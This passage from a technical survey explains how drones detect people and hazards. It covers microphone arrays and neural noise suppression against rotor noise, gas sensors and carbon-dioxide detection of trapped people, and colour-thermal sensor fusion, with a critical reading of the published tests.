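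These ratios compare total power over all frequencies, but some sounds stand out more than their ratios suggest. If the rotor noise were spread evenly over 8 kHz, a whistle 100 Hz wide would overlap with only an eightieth of the noise power, an advantage of 19 dB. A voice has a smaller advantage because its energy is divided among several harmonics, which shift in frequency as the person calls. A knock has hardly any because its energy is spread over many frequencies, though it is concentrated in a very short time.

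The rotor hum also changes pitch when the drone moves. Clayton, Wang and colleagues (2021), in *An embedded multichannel sound acquisition system for drone audition*, recorded a quadcopter outdoors and found several pitches at once, probably because the four motors turned at slightly different speeds. The pitches were steady while the drone hovered but varied when it moved at about 1 m/s, although the noise was hardly any louder. A filter tuned to the hum of a hovering drone would therefore miss part of the noise once the drone turned or moved away.

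### How several microphones find a direction

With two or more microphones, software can use the fact that sound reaches them at different times:

delay = spacing × sin(angle) / speed of sound

The angle is measured from straight ahead. For microphones 10 cm apart, a sound from straight ahead reaches both at once, while a sound from the side reaches one 0.29 milliseconds before the other. The software finds the delay by sliding one recording along the other until the two match best. One pair can't distinguish all directions, but an array with pairs facing different ways can find both the compass direction and the angle above or below the horizon.

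Beamforming uses the same delays to favour sound from a chosen direction. The software shifts each recording by the delay expected for that direction and adds the recordings together. A voice from that direction lines up across the recordings and adds, while sounds from elsewhere partly cancel. With M microphones, the voice's amplitude grows by a factor of M. Noise that differs randomly between the microphones grows by a factor of only √M, so the SNR improves by a factor of M in power, or 9 dB for eight microphones and 18 dB for 64. To search for a person, the software tries many directions and looks for the strongest output.

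The sound of each rotor reaches every microphone, so rotor noise is not random in this sense, and the direction with the strongest signal may be that of a rotor. Adaptive beamformers estimate the noise and subtract it. The version in *Egonoise Resilient Source Localization and Speech Enhancement for Drones* (Wu, Chiu and colleagues, 2025) has two branches. The first aligns the recordings for the person's direction and adds them, as above. The second removes everything that arrives from that direction, which should leave only noise. A filter uses the second branch to predict the noise remaining in the first, subtracts it, and keeps adjusting as the rotors change speed. If the assumed direction is wrong, some of the voice leaks into the noise branch and the filter subtracts that as well.

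Clayton's team estimated how much a microphone array could achieve under ideal conditions. They flew eight microphones above a quadcopter, recorded its noise, and later added speech recorded with the motors off. Two directional filtering methods improved the SNR by about 20 dB on average, and one raised it from −20 to 3.1 dB. However, the software had separate recordings of the speech and the noise. A search team would have only the mixture, and the researchers expect worse results in that case, particularly at low SNR.

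Small arrays also locate low-frequency sounds poorly. At 300 Hz, a sound wave is more than a metre long, so it reaches both sides of a 10 cm array almost in step, whatever its direction. Hoshiba, Washizaki and colleagues (2017), in *Design of UAV-Embedded Microphone Array System for Sound Source Localization*, compared two arrays in simulations with recorded drone noise. Sixteen microphones on a frame 1.8 m across almost always gave the right direction, even when the noise was stronger than the target sound. Twelve microphones in a ball 10 cm across did worse, giving the right direction less than 30% of the time at a signal-to-noise ratio of −20 dB with the faster of two methods.

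The larger frame took two hours to assemble and its wiring was exposed to rain, so the team preferred the ball. They had the ball's software ignore the half of the horizontal circle with the strongest rotor noise, which raised the faster method's success rate to about 97% at −10 dB. But the system can then miss a person calling from the ignored half unless the drone turns round. The slower method worked better in noise but took two to three seconds longer.

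The direction of a call is not enough to locate a person precisely. If a drone flying 30 m above level ground picks up a call from 45° below the horizon, the caller should be 30 m away horizontally. An error of 10° either way would put them between 21 and 43 m away. Fraunhofer FKIE, a German research institute, plans to fly its array around the source and find where the lines of direction cross. It was still testing this method when it described the system.

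### How a neural network removes the noise

A neural network can suppress noise even with a single microphone. The software cuts the recording into short overlapping slices and measures the strength of each frequency in each slice. The network then estimates which part of this pattern belongs to the voice. Some networks turn down the rest, and others produce a clean version of the pattern directly. The software converts the result back into sound.

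Researchers train such a network by adding drone noise to clean recordings of speech and adjusting the network until its output resembles the clean version. In *DroFiT*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2025) used 9,000 seconds of noise from one hovering drone and tested their network at SNRs from −5 to −30 dB. They scored the output with SI-SDR, which compares the part of a signal that matches the clean speech with everything else in it. This score rose from −17.1 to 9.8 dB, a very large improvement, but a score for intelligibility, which runs from 0 to 1, rose only from 0.56 to 0.67. The network evidently removed much of the noise without making the speech much easier to understand.

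For a search team, detecting that someone is calling matters more than understanding the words, and neither score measures detection. The training and test noise also came from the same drone in the same kind of flight. Noise from a different drone, or from the same one climbing in a gust, would be a domain shift, as an unfamiliar landscape is for a camera's detector.

A network trained on speech also learns to discard other sounds, because in every training example the correct output is a voice and everything else is noise. People trapped under rubble often knock on a pipe or a slab, because it takes less effort than shouting. A knock has no vocal harmonics and lasts only a fraction of a second, so the network may remove it as part of the rotor noise.

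### Voices and knocks in DroneAudioset

Many tests mix speech and drone noise on a computer, but Gupta and colleagues recorded most of their material with the rotors running while a loudspeaker played, so the microphones picked up both sounds and the echoes of the room. The collection, published in October 2025, contains 23.5 hours of sound. The team fixed two drones, 33 and 45 cm across, to a metal frame with 17 microphones, eight below the drone and nine above it, including one in the centre. They recorded in three rooms, with the loudspeaker 1 to 9 m away and as loud as either speech or a scream. The SNRs ran from −57.2 to −2.5 dB, so the drone noise was always louder than the sound from the loudspeaker, even though the loudspeaker was closer than the person in the shout example.

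The team then tried to recover the sounds with software that other researchers had already trained. One network, trained on speech, suppressed the noise. A second labelled what remained as a voice, another human sound (such as knocking, clapping or footsteps), a non-human sound (such as fire or dripping water) or silence. The team scored each class by its F1 score:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

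It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either precision or recall is low.

| SNR | Voices | Knocking, clapping and similar | Non-human sounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| No drone | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| Above −10 dB | 0.87 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| −20 to −10 dB | 0.84 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| −30 to −20 dB | 0.42 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Below −30 dB | 0.26 | 0.04 | 0.13 |

The shout from 30 m is at around −20 dB, where the score for voices falls by half. With the microphones 25 or 50 cm from the rotors, the shout would fall into one of the two lowest groups.

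Voices made up three fifths of the sounds played, so a program that labelled every sound a voice would have an F1 score of 0.75, which makes the higher scores for voices less impressive than they look. The lower scores don't directly give the share of people missed, because an F1 score of 0.42 could mean that the software found 27% of the voices with no false alarms, or that it found more of them with many false alarms. The tests used only recordings in which the loudspeaker was playing, so they don't show how often the software would report a voice when there was only rotor noise.

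The software identified knocking and clapping poorly even in the least noisy recordings. It labelled many of these sounds as silence, so an operator would not know it had missed them. Gupta and colleagues blame the noise suppression, which was designed for voices, but their measurements only partly support this. In the least noisy group, the suppressed recordings of knocks and similar sounds matched the originals almost as well as those of voices did (an SI-SDR of −14.0 dB against −12.4 dB), yet their F1 score was only 0.23, against 0.87 for voices. The labelling network may have needed cleaner knocks than the noise-suppression network could produce. F1 scores for the unprocessed recordings would help to separate the two causes, but the team published none.

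Adding a beamformer before the first network did not help consistently. For voices, it lowered the F1 score in the three less noisy groups and raised it from 0.26 to 0.31 in the noisiest. The team had told the software exactly where the loudspeaker was, but in a search the software would have to find the direction itself, which is hardest when the noise is strongest.

### Microphone position and throttle

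DroneAudioset also shows that the result depends heavily on where the microphones are. Those below the drone are nearer to people on the ground, but the propellers blow air straight at them, and they generally gave the worst recordings. At high throttle, all the microphones 25 cm from the drone did badly. At 50 cm, those above the drone did much better at either throttle setting, while those below improved only at low throttle. Clayton and colleagues mounted their microphones 18 cm above the drone, fitted them with windshields, and found no obvious wind noise in a light breeze.

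Low throttle reduced the noise of the two drones by 13 and 15 dB, more than eight microphones gain by simple beamforming. Gupta and colleagues therefore recommend reducing throttle while the drone listens. A pilot can reduce it only so far, because a hovering drone has to produce enough thrust to carry its own weight. The drones in this test didn't have to, because a frame held them up. Landing and stopping the motors would remove the drone's own noise, but it could then listen from only one place at a time.

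The smaller drone gave better recordings than the larger one, even with the loudspeaker further away. But a small drone can carry fewer microphones and less computing equipment. Gupta and colleagues processed their recordings on a workstation, where beamforming alone took about 20 GB of memory. Lee and colleagues designed their network to need about a seventeenth of the computation of an older one, but have tested it only on stored recordings.

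The fixed frame also left out the small corrections that a hovering drone constantly makes, which change the pitch of its rotors. All three rooms were indoors, and the loudspeaker was always in the same direction. Gupta and colleagues expect that outdoors, wind will be a bigger problem than echoes, and the SNR will be lower because people are usually further away.

### An array and a network together

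Wu and colleagues report much better results from combining the two approaches. Their two-branch beamformer processes the sound from six microphones on a small drone, and a network then removes the remaining noise. They trained this network on the beamformer's output, so it learned to handle the noise and distortion the beamformer leaves behind. In tests on 2,000 clips at SNRs down to −30 dB, the combination did better than either part alone and two older methods.

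At an input SNR of −30 dB, the SNR improved by 72 dB, which would leave the voice 42 dB stronger than the noise. This figure is a poor measure of voice quality, because a network can remove almost all the noise by muting everything except the clearest syllables. As in Lee's study, the researchers mixed speech with recorded drone noise on a computer. Every clip contained speech, so the test could not reveal false alarms either.

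From these results, Wu and colleagues calculated how far away the system could detect someone:

range in metres = 10^((source level at 1 m − noise level at the microphone − lowest usable SNR) / 20)

For a 90 dB shout, 80 dB of noise and a lowest usable SNR of −30 dB, the calculated range is 100 m. This range was not tested in flight, and it depends heavily on the noise level. With 92 dB at the microphones, about what the larger drone in DroneAudioset produced at 1 m at high throttle, the same formula gives only 25 m. For a person speaking at 60 dB, the range is about 3 m even with 80 dB of noise. The formula assumes open air, so it would overestimate the range for someone under rubble.

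### Tests in flight

The 2019 Signal Processing Cup, a student competition run by the engineering society IEEE, showed how much harder listening becomes when the drone is flying. Twenty teams received recordings from eight microphones under a quadcopter and had to work out the direction of a loudspeaker to within 10°. *Audio-Based Search and Rescue with a Drone* (Deleforge, Di Carlo and colleagues, 2019) describes the tasks and results.

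In the easier task, the organisers added speech from a fixed direction to separately recorded drone noise, at SNRs from −20 to 5 dB. The best teams got more than 95% of the directions right. They did equally well on in-flight recordings of a loudspeaker playing white noise, a steady hiss that covers a wide range of frequencies. The task closest to a real search used speech recorded in flight, at an SNR of about −15 dB. The organisers' own software, a well-regarded standard method, was right at 1 of 240 moments, while random guessing would be right at about two. Only nine teams got more than 5% right, and the winning team reached 65%.

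Finding a person's direction by sound is harder from a moving drone, partly because the direction keeps changing, so the software can't average over a long recording. Each estimate covered only half a second. Several teams did better by assuming that the direction changes smoothly and correcting estimates that jumped. Many also used the recorded speed of each propeller to predict its noise, which a rescue drone could do too if its motor controllers report propeller speeds.

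All these flights were indoors, in rooms with little echo and hardly any background noise. The teams also knew that a loudspeaker was playing in every recording, whereas a rescue team must first find out whether anyone is calling. Most research has focused on the same problem as the competition. Martinez-Carranza and Rascon (2020), in *A Review on Auditory Perception for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, found that most work on listening from drones tries to locate sounds on the ground and only a few studies try to detect or classify them. A later systematic review by Chevtchenko covers 49 studies, published between 2014 and 2024, on using drones to locate sounds.

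Published tests in outdoor flight are much rarer. Hoshiba and colleagues made more than ten test flights with their ball of 12 microphones and report that every attempt to locate a sound succeeded. They then demonstrated the system in light rain, where it showed the operator the direction of sounds during the flight. But the conditions were favourable. A voice or whistle about 10 m from the drone gave an SNR of roughly −10 to 0 dB, and the SNR in the demonstration was above −10 dB. By the distance formula, moving from 10 to 30 m would lower the SNR by another 9.5 dB. They conclude that finding people in a disaster area needs a method that tolerates more noise, and one that can tell human sounds from the others at the site.

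Fraunhofer FKIE has been developing a larger array called LUCY, which hangs under the drone. General Aviation News (2021) quotes its developer, Macarena Varela, as saying that tests in open fields had been "highly successful". The institute has since located short, sharp sounds with a 32-microphone version and was building one with 64. LUCY's filter is meant to pick out screams and tapping, the sounds that had the worst results in DroneAudioset, from rotor noise, wind and rain. According to Fraunhofer FKIE, early versions detected such sounds very well amid other noise, but its description of LUCY gives no detection rate, false-alarm rate or distance.

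## What can gas sensors on a drone detect?

Most gas sensors have to touch the gas, whereas cameras, radars and microphones work at a distance. A drone carrying a gas sensor measures only the air at a single point, and its propellers disturb that air. The sensor can still warn of dangers that an ordinary camera doesn't show, such as leaking methane. In principle, it could also detect the breath of someone who is buried, silent and motionless.

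### Three kinds of sensor

A metal-oxide sensor contains a heated film, often of tin oxide, whose electrical resistance changes when gas reacts with its surface. It is cheap and light and responds to many gases. *An early warning AI-powered portable system to reduce workload* (2021) describes a sensor pack for a small drone in which one tin-oxide sensor responds to smoke, liquefied petroleum gas, propane, hydrogen and methane. Its output voltage rises for any of them, so the operator can't tell from the voltage alone which gas is present.

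In an electrochemical sensor, the gas reacts at an electrode and produces a small current or voltage. Manufacturers design each cell for one gas, such as carbon monoxide, hydrogen sulphide or oxygen. These cells are more selective than metal-oxide sensors, but they can still respond to other gases. Hydrogen, for example, can trigger many carbon monoxide cells. The cells also lose sensitivity with age.

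An infrared carbon dioxide sensor shines infrared light through a small chamber of air and measures how much the gas absorbs. Few other gases absorb the same wavelength, so they rarely cause false readings. Detecting a person this way is difficult because ordinary air already contains about 420 parts per million (ppm) of carbon dioxide, and the readings fluctuate. *An Analysis on the Performance of a Mobile Platform with Gas Sensors* (Anyfantis and Blionas, 2021) reports 3,600 readings of fresh air that one such sensor took in an hour. They averaged 426 ppm but ranged from 350 to 535. To avoid false alarms, a single reading would have to be about 11% above the average, or 472 ppm, to count as a sign of a person. Averaging many readings would allow a lower threshold but slow the search.

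### Why identical air can give different readings

For a metal-oxide sensor, software calculates the concentration from the resistance:

concentration = 10^b × (R / R₀)^k

R is the measured resistance and R₀ is the resistance in clean air, while b and k depend on the gas and the sensor. *Calibration-Free Gas Source Localization with Mobile Robots* (Jin, Duranceau and colleagues, 2026) uses a common sensor for which k is −1.58 for ethanol. According to the sensor's data sheet, R₀ can be anywhere from 100 to 1,500 kilohms in a new sensor. If the software assumes 100 kilohms and the true value is 1,500, the concentration it calculates is about 1/72 of the true concentration.

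Humidity, temperature, other gases and ageing also change a gas sensor's response. Regular calibration with known gas mixtures would correct for this, but a rescue team can hardly do that at a disaster site.

Carbon dioxide sensors have similar problems. *Heterogeneous Ground and Air Platforms, Homogeneous Sensing* (2021) describes robots built for an underground search competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. The ground robots sometimes missed the gas when they used a fixed threshold, because air pressure, altitude and temperature affected the sensor. The team therefore had them look for a sudden rise within a room. This avoids constant recalibration but could miss a gradual rise.

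### Patchy plumes and slow sensors

Turbulence breaks a plume of gas into thin filaments with cleaner air between them. The filaments pass in quick succession near the source and less often further away. A drone hovering downwind of a leak can measure clean air because no filament is passing. Waiting longer gives a more reliable average but uses more of the battery.

Many sensors are also too slow to follow these changes. *Exploiting plume structure to decode gas source distance using metal-oxide gas sensors* (Schmuker, Bahr and Huerta, 2016) gives a time constant of 1 to 10 seconds for the rise of a metal-oxide sensor's signal and around 100 seconds for its recovery. A drone flying at 5 m/s covers 500 m in one recovery time constant, after which about 37% of the signal remains. The signal takes three time constants, or 1,500 m of flight, to fall to 5%. A map of the raw readings would show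 a long tail of gas where the air was clean, and a second, smaller leak could disappear in that tail.

The slow rise causes the opposite error. A drone at 5 m/s crosses a plume 5 m wide in one second. With a rise constant of 5 seconds, the signal reaches only 18% of its full value:

1 − e^(−1/5) = 0.18

Some sensors are much faster. The one Jin and colleagues used has time constants of 2.04 seconds for the rise and 4.57 seconds for the recovery. With that sensor, the same drone would cover about 23 m in one recovery time constant, and the signal would reach 39% of its full value inside the plume. But even on their slow ground robot, measuring while moving lowered the readings and shifted the peak away from its true position.

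### Methods for extracting faster signals

The initial rise of a metal-oxide sensor's signal is much faster than its recovery, so software can look for new rises and ignore the slow decay. Schmuker and colleagues smoothed the signal, calculated its rate of change, and counted the "bouts" in which the filtered signal was rising. In wind-tunnel recordings made 0.25 to 1.45 m from a gas outlet, the number of bouts fell with distance and predicted the distance with a typical error of 0.18 m. The count does not give the gas concentration, and the best predictions also needed the wind speed. The air in the tunnel moved at no more than 0.34 m/s, far less than the wind around most drones.

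Drix and Schmuker (2020), in *Resolving fast gas transients with Metal-Oxide sensors*, used a Kalman filter, which continually updates an estimate from noisy data, to find when each puff arrived. They estimate that it can separate puffs 1 to 3 seconds apart. By comparing arrival times at two sensor boards, they could also tell which way a puff was travelling. This method also does not give the absolute concentration, and because it discards the falling part of the signal, it doesn't show when the gas has gone. The puffs came from a bottle of alcohol vapour and were detectable up to 50 cm away in still air.

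A faster sensor needs less correction. In *High-speed odour sensing using miniaturised electronic nose*, Dennler, Drix and colleagues (2024) heated tiny metal-oxide sensors to 400 °C and let them cool to 150 °C twenty times a second. Software then identified each odour from how the sensors' resistance changed during the cycle. In the laboratory, it correctly identified every pulse lasting 50 milliseconds or longer, but it could choose only between clean air and the four odours it had been trained on. In a separate test, software trained on odours at full concentration was 100% accurate at that concentration but only 81% accurate at 60% of it. An unfamiliar mixture of smoke and solvents would differ much more from the training data.

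### What the rotors do to the gas

A hovering drone stays up by pushing air down. A 1 kg drone with four 25 cm propellers has to move more than 50 cubic metres of air a minute, which dilutes any gas below the drone and blows it aside.

Schaab, Karbach and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Drone-based Mapping of Volcanic Gases using Gas Tomography*, flew a carbon dioxide sensor over mud volcanoes at the foot of Mount Etna, where gas escapes from vents in the ground. The sensor detected the gas only once during the flight, but it showed raised levels above the vents when they carried it over the site by hand. They blame the drone's downwash, though a person on foot can also hold a sensor closer to a vent. Researchers commonly fly such sensors over larger volcanoes, where the gas is easier to find because plumes can be hundreds of metres wide. Even there, fresh air from above the drone makes the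 measurement less precise.

A small indoor test shows how much a gas sensor's reading can differ between a hovering drone and a landed one. *AeRove* (Polillio and Swissler, 2026) describes a 175 g drone that can fly, land on a pipe and roll along it. The researchers released carbon dioxide from a canister for two seconds in a room that already contained about 1,000 ppm. When the drone hovered 30 cm above the release point, its sensor peaked at about 1,071 ppm. When it sat on the pipe with its rotors stopped, the sensor reached about 2,200 ppm. The rise above background was about 71 ppm while hovering and 1,200 ppm on the pipe, a factor of 17.

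The rotors may not have caused all of this difference, because the perched drone was also closer to the gas. A measurement from 30 cm away with the rotors stopped would separate the two effects, but Polillio and Swissler don't report one. Their graph also shows representative runs rather than an average over many.

A second test compared a sensor under the body of a hovering drone with one on a 50 cm probe that reached outside the rotor wash. The sensor under the body responded faster and more strongly, because the propellers drew gas from above and blew it over the sensor. This arrangement suits a drone that climbs a vertical pipe towards a leak, but over rubble the gas comes from below and the same airflow pushes it away.

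With a laser sensor, the drone can stay out of the gas. Schaab and colleagues put the sensor on a tripod and a reflector on a drone, then measured the total carbon dioxide along the beam, in ppm multiplied by metres (ppm·m). A plume 2 m wide with 1,000 ppm of extra carbon dioxide adds 2,000 ppm·m to the roughly 21,000 ppm·m from ordinary air along a 50 m beam. A single beam gives only the total, not the gas's position along it, so the team combined beams from many angles into a map, a technique called gas tomography. They also shifted each beam's position to allow for wind, assuming the gas took three seconds to rise to the beam.

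The resulting map broadly matched the readings taken on foot, but there was no independent map of the gas to check either against. Collecting the data took about an hour, with one person flying the drone and another aiming the laser. *Visual Cooperative Drone Tracking for Open-Path Gas Measurements* (2026) describes a ground unit with a zoom camera that can spot the drone from 100 m and follow it. The laser still needs a clear line to the reflector, so it can't measure gas inside rubble.

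### Estimating the source from scattered readings

A high reading shows where gas has drifted, which may be far from where it escapes. To estimate where the leak is, software can divide the area into cells and use a model of airflow to predict, for a leak in each cell, the concentration at every point the robot has visited. The closer the predictions are to the measurements, the more likely the leak is to be in that cell. The robot then moves to where new readings should be most informative, and the software repeats the calculation.

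An uncalibrated sensor's output is not a true concentration, so it can't be compared directly with the predictions. Jin and colleagues compare ranks instead. Each measurement's rank is the share of all measurements that are no higher than it, and the software ranks the predictions in the same way.

| Point | Sensor output (rank) | Prediction if leak is in cell A (rank) | Prediction if leak is in cell B (rank) |
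|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 V (0.25) | 10 ppm (0.25) | 300 ppm (1.00) |
| 2 | 0.9 V (1.00) | 400 ppm (1.00) | 20 ppm (0.25) |
| 3 | 0.5 V (0.75) | 60 ppm (0.75) | 50 ppm (0.50) |
| 4 | 0.3 V (0.50) | 20 ppm (0.50) | 100 ppm (0.75) |

Cell A fits perfectly, although volts and ppm are on different scales. The software turns the differences in rank into a relative probability:

probability ∝ exp[−½ × n/(n + 1) × (sum of squared rank differences) / σ²]

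Here n is the number of measurements and σ² represents the expected errors of the model and the sensor. The factor n/(n + 1) brings the cells' probabilities somewhat closer together when there are few measurements. For cell B the squared differences add up to 1.25, so if σ² is 0.1, cell A is about 150 times as probable as cell B.

Jin and colleagues tested the method with a ground robot in a wind tunnel, 18 m long and 4 m wide, that contained obstacles and a source of ethanol vapour. They ran fifteen experiments with ranks and fifteen with the raw values, using two uncalibrated sensor boards. The rank method located the source with both boards, apart from some outliers, but the raw values did not lead to the true position.

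The method assumes a single steady leak, a known layout and a known wind speed at the inlet. It also assumes that a higher sensor reading means a higher concentration. On a fast drone, a sensor still recovering from one plume could read higher in clean air than in a weak plume, and rotor wash could also change the order of the readings. Like the software that looks for breathing in radar echoes, the method always gives a location, even if there is nothing to find.

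In *Airflow Source Seeking on Small Quadrotors Using a Single Flow Sensor*, Thomas, Bridges and Bergbreiter (2026) try to avoid relying on a slow gas sensor by having a drone follow the wind, as moths do once they smell something. Their palm-sized drone, which carried no gas sensor, found its way to a fan in an indoor arena, but airflow above 1.5 m/s usually pushed it off position.

### Can carbon dioxide reveal a hidden person?

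Exhaled air contains about 40,000 to 53,000 ppm of carbon dioxide, roughly a hundred times as much as fresh air. What matters to a search team is how much remains after the breath has mixed with the air around the person. For a space in the rubble, Anyfantis and Blionas calculate the level at which the concentration settles:

concentration = (F × fresh-air level + E × exhaled level) / (F + E)

F is the flow of fresh air into the space and E is the flow of exhaled air. An adult exhales about 8 litres a minute. If 1 cubic metre of fresh air enters each minute, the carbon dioxide concentration settles at about 730 ppm, assuming 40,000 ppm in the breath and 420 ppm in the fresh air. In a space of 10 cubic metres, that takes about 50 minutes. With 7 cubic metres of fresh air a minute, the concentration reaches only 465 ppm, the lowest level the sensor could distinguish from fresh air. A draught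 of 3 m/s through a gap 20 cm square would supply that much air. For a three-year-old child, about 2 cubic metres a minute is enough to keep the concentration down to that level.

Anyfantis and Blionas tested the formula with volunteers in an office, a storage cupboard and a guard post, and report that the measurements agreed with it. But the two researchers already knew that someone was inside, so the tests did not involve searching for people.

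In *Evaluation of a Sensor System for Detecting Humans Trapped under Rubble*, Zhang, Sessa and colleagues (2018) tested whether a carbon dioxide sensor could locate a person hidden in a simulated collapsed building of 8 by 24 m in Singapore. They pushed the sensor into gaps in the rubble on a long pole. It failed to locate the person in three of nine trials, once because of a hardware fault and twice because of conditions at the site, such as wind in an open area. The table shows the results for the areas they assessed.

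| | Person there | Person not there |
|---|---|---|
| Raised carbon dioxide | 6 | 38 |
| No raised carbon dioxide | 2 | 43 |

The sensor flagged six of the eight areas that contained a person, but 38 of its 44 flags were wrong. Before any measurement, an area had about a 9% chance of containing a person. A flag raised this to 14%, and the absence of a flag lowered it to 4%. The readings could therefore help a team decide where to look first, but they could neither confirm nor rule out a person. These figures may be too favourable, because Zhang and colleagues used the same trials to choose the threshold for a flag.

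Some of the false alarms had simple explanations. In one trial, the person had crawled through a tunnel to reach the hiding place, and carbon dioxide levels were higher along the route. In another, the gas filled a whole corridor. Zhang and colleagues also suspect that grass and animals raised the level in one area. At a real site, rescuers, engines and fires would also give off carbon dioxide.

No published trial appears to show a flying drone finding a hidden person by their carbon dioxide. The pole used in Singapore had no rotors and stayed inside the gaps for more than two minutes. A hovering drone would sample the air above the rubble, where the breath is diluted, and its rotors could blow fresh air into the gaps.

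Chemicals other than carbon dioxide might identify people more specifically. *Development of an automated human scent olfactometer* reports that detection dogs alerted to human breath alone in 88% of trials. But breath contains many other compounds, so the result does not show that a carbon dioxide sensor could do the same. *Scent Goes Digital* describes a sensor on a rubble-searching robot that responds to small odour molecules from victims. Acetone and heptanal are among the markers of living people, while cadaverine and putrescine indicate the dead. CEA-List, a French research institute, describes an artificial nose for a similar purpose, mounted on a small robot. A drone brings the robot to the site and the robot enters the rubble, so the drone does not have to detect the scent in flight.

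### Warning of leaks and fire gases

Gas sensors are better suited to warning a team about dangerous air than to finding people. Methane makes up about 2 ppm of ordinary air and can explode at about 50,000 ppm. An alarm set at a tenth of that level goes off at about 2,500 times the background, whereas the adult in the example less than doubled the carbon dioxide around them. Carbon monoxide from a fire also stands out because ordinary air contains very little of it. The team can keep people away without knowing exactly where the gas comes from, and a false response to another flammable gas may still be a useful warning. The sensor pack with the tin-oxide sensor used cameras to look for people and the gas sensor to help judge whether a rescue was feasible.

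Direct evidence from small drones is still limited. For safety, Polillio and Swissler used green lights instead of gas leaks in their autonomous pipe inspections, so those trials tested navigation and the camera but not gas detection. Their separate test with carbon dioxide shows why a low reading from a hovering drone does not mean an area is clear. Landing and stopping the rotors gives a better measurement, as it does for listening, but only in one place.

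## Can several sensors together, or the software itself, catch a failure?

Any of a drone's sensors can miss a person without any visible sign of failure. A second sensor may help, because sensors often fail for different reasons. A thermal camera works in darkness, when a colour camera does not, but it can miss a person on warm ground whom a colour camera would show clearly. Combining data or detections from several sensors is called sensor fusion. Software can also try to estimate its own reliability from its confidence scores or from the quality of the images it receives. Both approaches have the most difficulty when every sensor misses a person for the same reason.

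### Combining images, features or detections

Early fusion combines the raw images. Software lines up the thermal image with the colour one and stacks them, so that each pixel has four values (red, green, blue and heat) instead of three, and one detector searches the stack. Some systems blend the images instead:

blended value = (1 − a) × colour + a × thermal

Blending can destroy information. In an equal blend, a colour value of 100 and a thermal value of 200 give 150, and so do 200 and 100. *Multi-temporal Adaptive Red-Green-Blue and Long-Wave Infrared Fusion* (2025) tested different blends on drone images of landmines. Moderate blends scored higher than either camera alone. The score was still 91.4% with 40% thermal, but it fell steeply as the thermal share rose further. Stacking keeps the values separate, but *Aligned Radiometric RGB-Thermal Fusion for UAV Facade Anomaly Screening* (2026)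 notes, citing earlier work, that the two images can still interfere with each other inside the detector.

Feature fusion happens later. Each image first passes through its own network layers, which turn it into maps of learned patterns such as edges and warm blobs, and the software then merges the maps. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *MQCODet*, describe a version for finding people from drones. At each point, their network estimates how far the colour features are out of place and shifts them to match the thermal ones. It then rates the reliability R of each camera at that point, from 0 to 1, and mixes their features in proportion:

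weight of colour = R_colour / (R_colour + R_thermal)

If the colour image gets a rating of 0.2 and the thermal image 0.8, thermal supplies four fifths of the mixture. If both get 0.1, each supplies half, as it would if both had 0.9. The weights therefore determine how much the detector relies on each camera, but they don't show that both may be poor. The network also learns its ratings from people whom annotators marked, so it never learns from a person hidden from both cameras.

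Late fusion runs a complete detector on each image and combines the detections. In *Fusion or Confusion?* (2025), Dionne-Pierre, Foucher and colleagues used it to survey great blue herons and their nests from a drone. One detector searched the colour images for nests and birds, and another searched the thermal images for birds. Where their detections overlapped, a decision tree (a short series of yes-or-no tests, learned from labelled examples) chose the final label or rejected the object as a false alarm. When only one detector found something, the software usually kept it.

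### When one camera is displaced, blinded or missing

Two cameras on a drone rarely show exactly the same view. With the 13 mm lens and 12 µm pixels of the earlier thermal example, turning one camera by half a degree relative to the other shifts its image by about 9 pixels. From 60 m, that is the full width of the adult lying down. If the drone is flying at 10 m/s, a delay of a twentieth of a second between the cameras has the same effect, because the drone travels half a metre in that time.

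Early fusion then places the person's warmth on the grass beside their outline. Feature fusion can correct small shifts, but the network for finding people limits each correction to two cells of its grid, or 8 pixels at the finest level. Late fusion does not need the pixels to match, but the boxes from the two cameras still have to overlap. If they don't, the software counts one person as two, each seen by one camera, and a system that requires a detection from both cameras drops both. *Early versus Late RGB–Infrared Fusion for Counter-UAV Detection* (2026), which tested drone detection, found that early fusion scored better but late fusion remained usable when the frames were misaligned.

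Alignment can fail often. Dionne-Pierre's team lined up their images with matching software, discarded the pairs with too much error, and kept only 39% of the pairs that showed a heron or a nest. *Graph-based Semantic Calibration Network for Unaligned UAV RGBT Image Semantic Segmentation* (2026) leaves in the misalignment that practical two-camera drones produce, whereas an earlier drone benchmark requires its images to match pixel by pixel. Scores on carefully aligned images may therefore overstate how well a drone would perform in the field.

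A blinded camera still sends data, which can make detection less accurate when software combines it with data from a working camera. *InfraNet* (Feng et al., 2026) tested this by adding artificial fog to colour images of pedestrians while leaving the thermal images clean. When the software weighted the colour image by a learned quality score, average precision stayed between 67.6 and 67.8 out of 100 as the fog thickened. Without that weighting, it fell from 66.9 to 61.8. Real fog also weakens the thermal image, so this test shows only what happens when one good camera remains.

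Two other methods limit the damage from one poor image. *Alignment-Aware and Reliability-Gated Multimodal Fusion for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Detection* (2026) blurred either the colour or the thermal image and found little change in how well its system detected drones. *Modality-Decoupled RGB-Thermal Object Detector via Query Fusion* (2026) keeps a separate detector for each camera and passes only high-quality candidate detections between them, so a bad image has less influence.

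If a detector that combines two cameras loses one completely, it can perform worse than a detector built to use only the remaining camera. In *Residual Optimal Transport-Based Experts Collaboration Towards Modality-Aware Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2026), one fused detector scored 78.7 mAP with both images and 35.0 when one image was missing from every pair. A detector designed for missing images still scored 76.0. *On Modality Incomplete Infrared-Visible Object Detection* (2025) suggests that fused detectors can learn to rely too much on one camera. On one dataset, a detector that relied heavily on thermal images scored 28.4 when it received only colour images, while one designed to avoid this scored 37.8. None of the images in these tests came from drones.

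Late fusion handles a missing camera more easily, because the other detector still works as before. The software can also alert the operator when a camera stops sending data. Condensation on a lens is harder to detect, because the camera keeps sending images.

### How much does a second camera improve detection?

Colour and thermal cameras together usually do better than either alone, but not with every method. *UAVD-Mamba* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compares detectors on DroneVehicle, a public collection of drone images of five kinds of vehicle. YOLOv11 scored 75.3 mAP with colour images and 79.3 with thermal ones. The paper's own detector, which builds on YOLOv11 and combines both kinds of image, scored 83.0. Six earlier fusion methods scored between 74.2 and 79.4, below the 79.6 of the best thermal-only detector.

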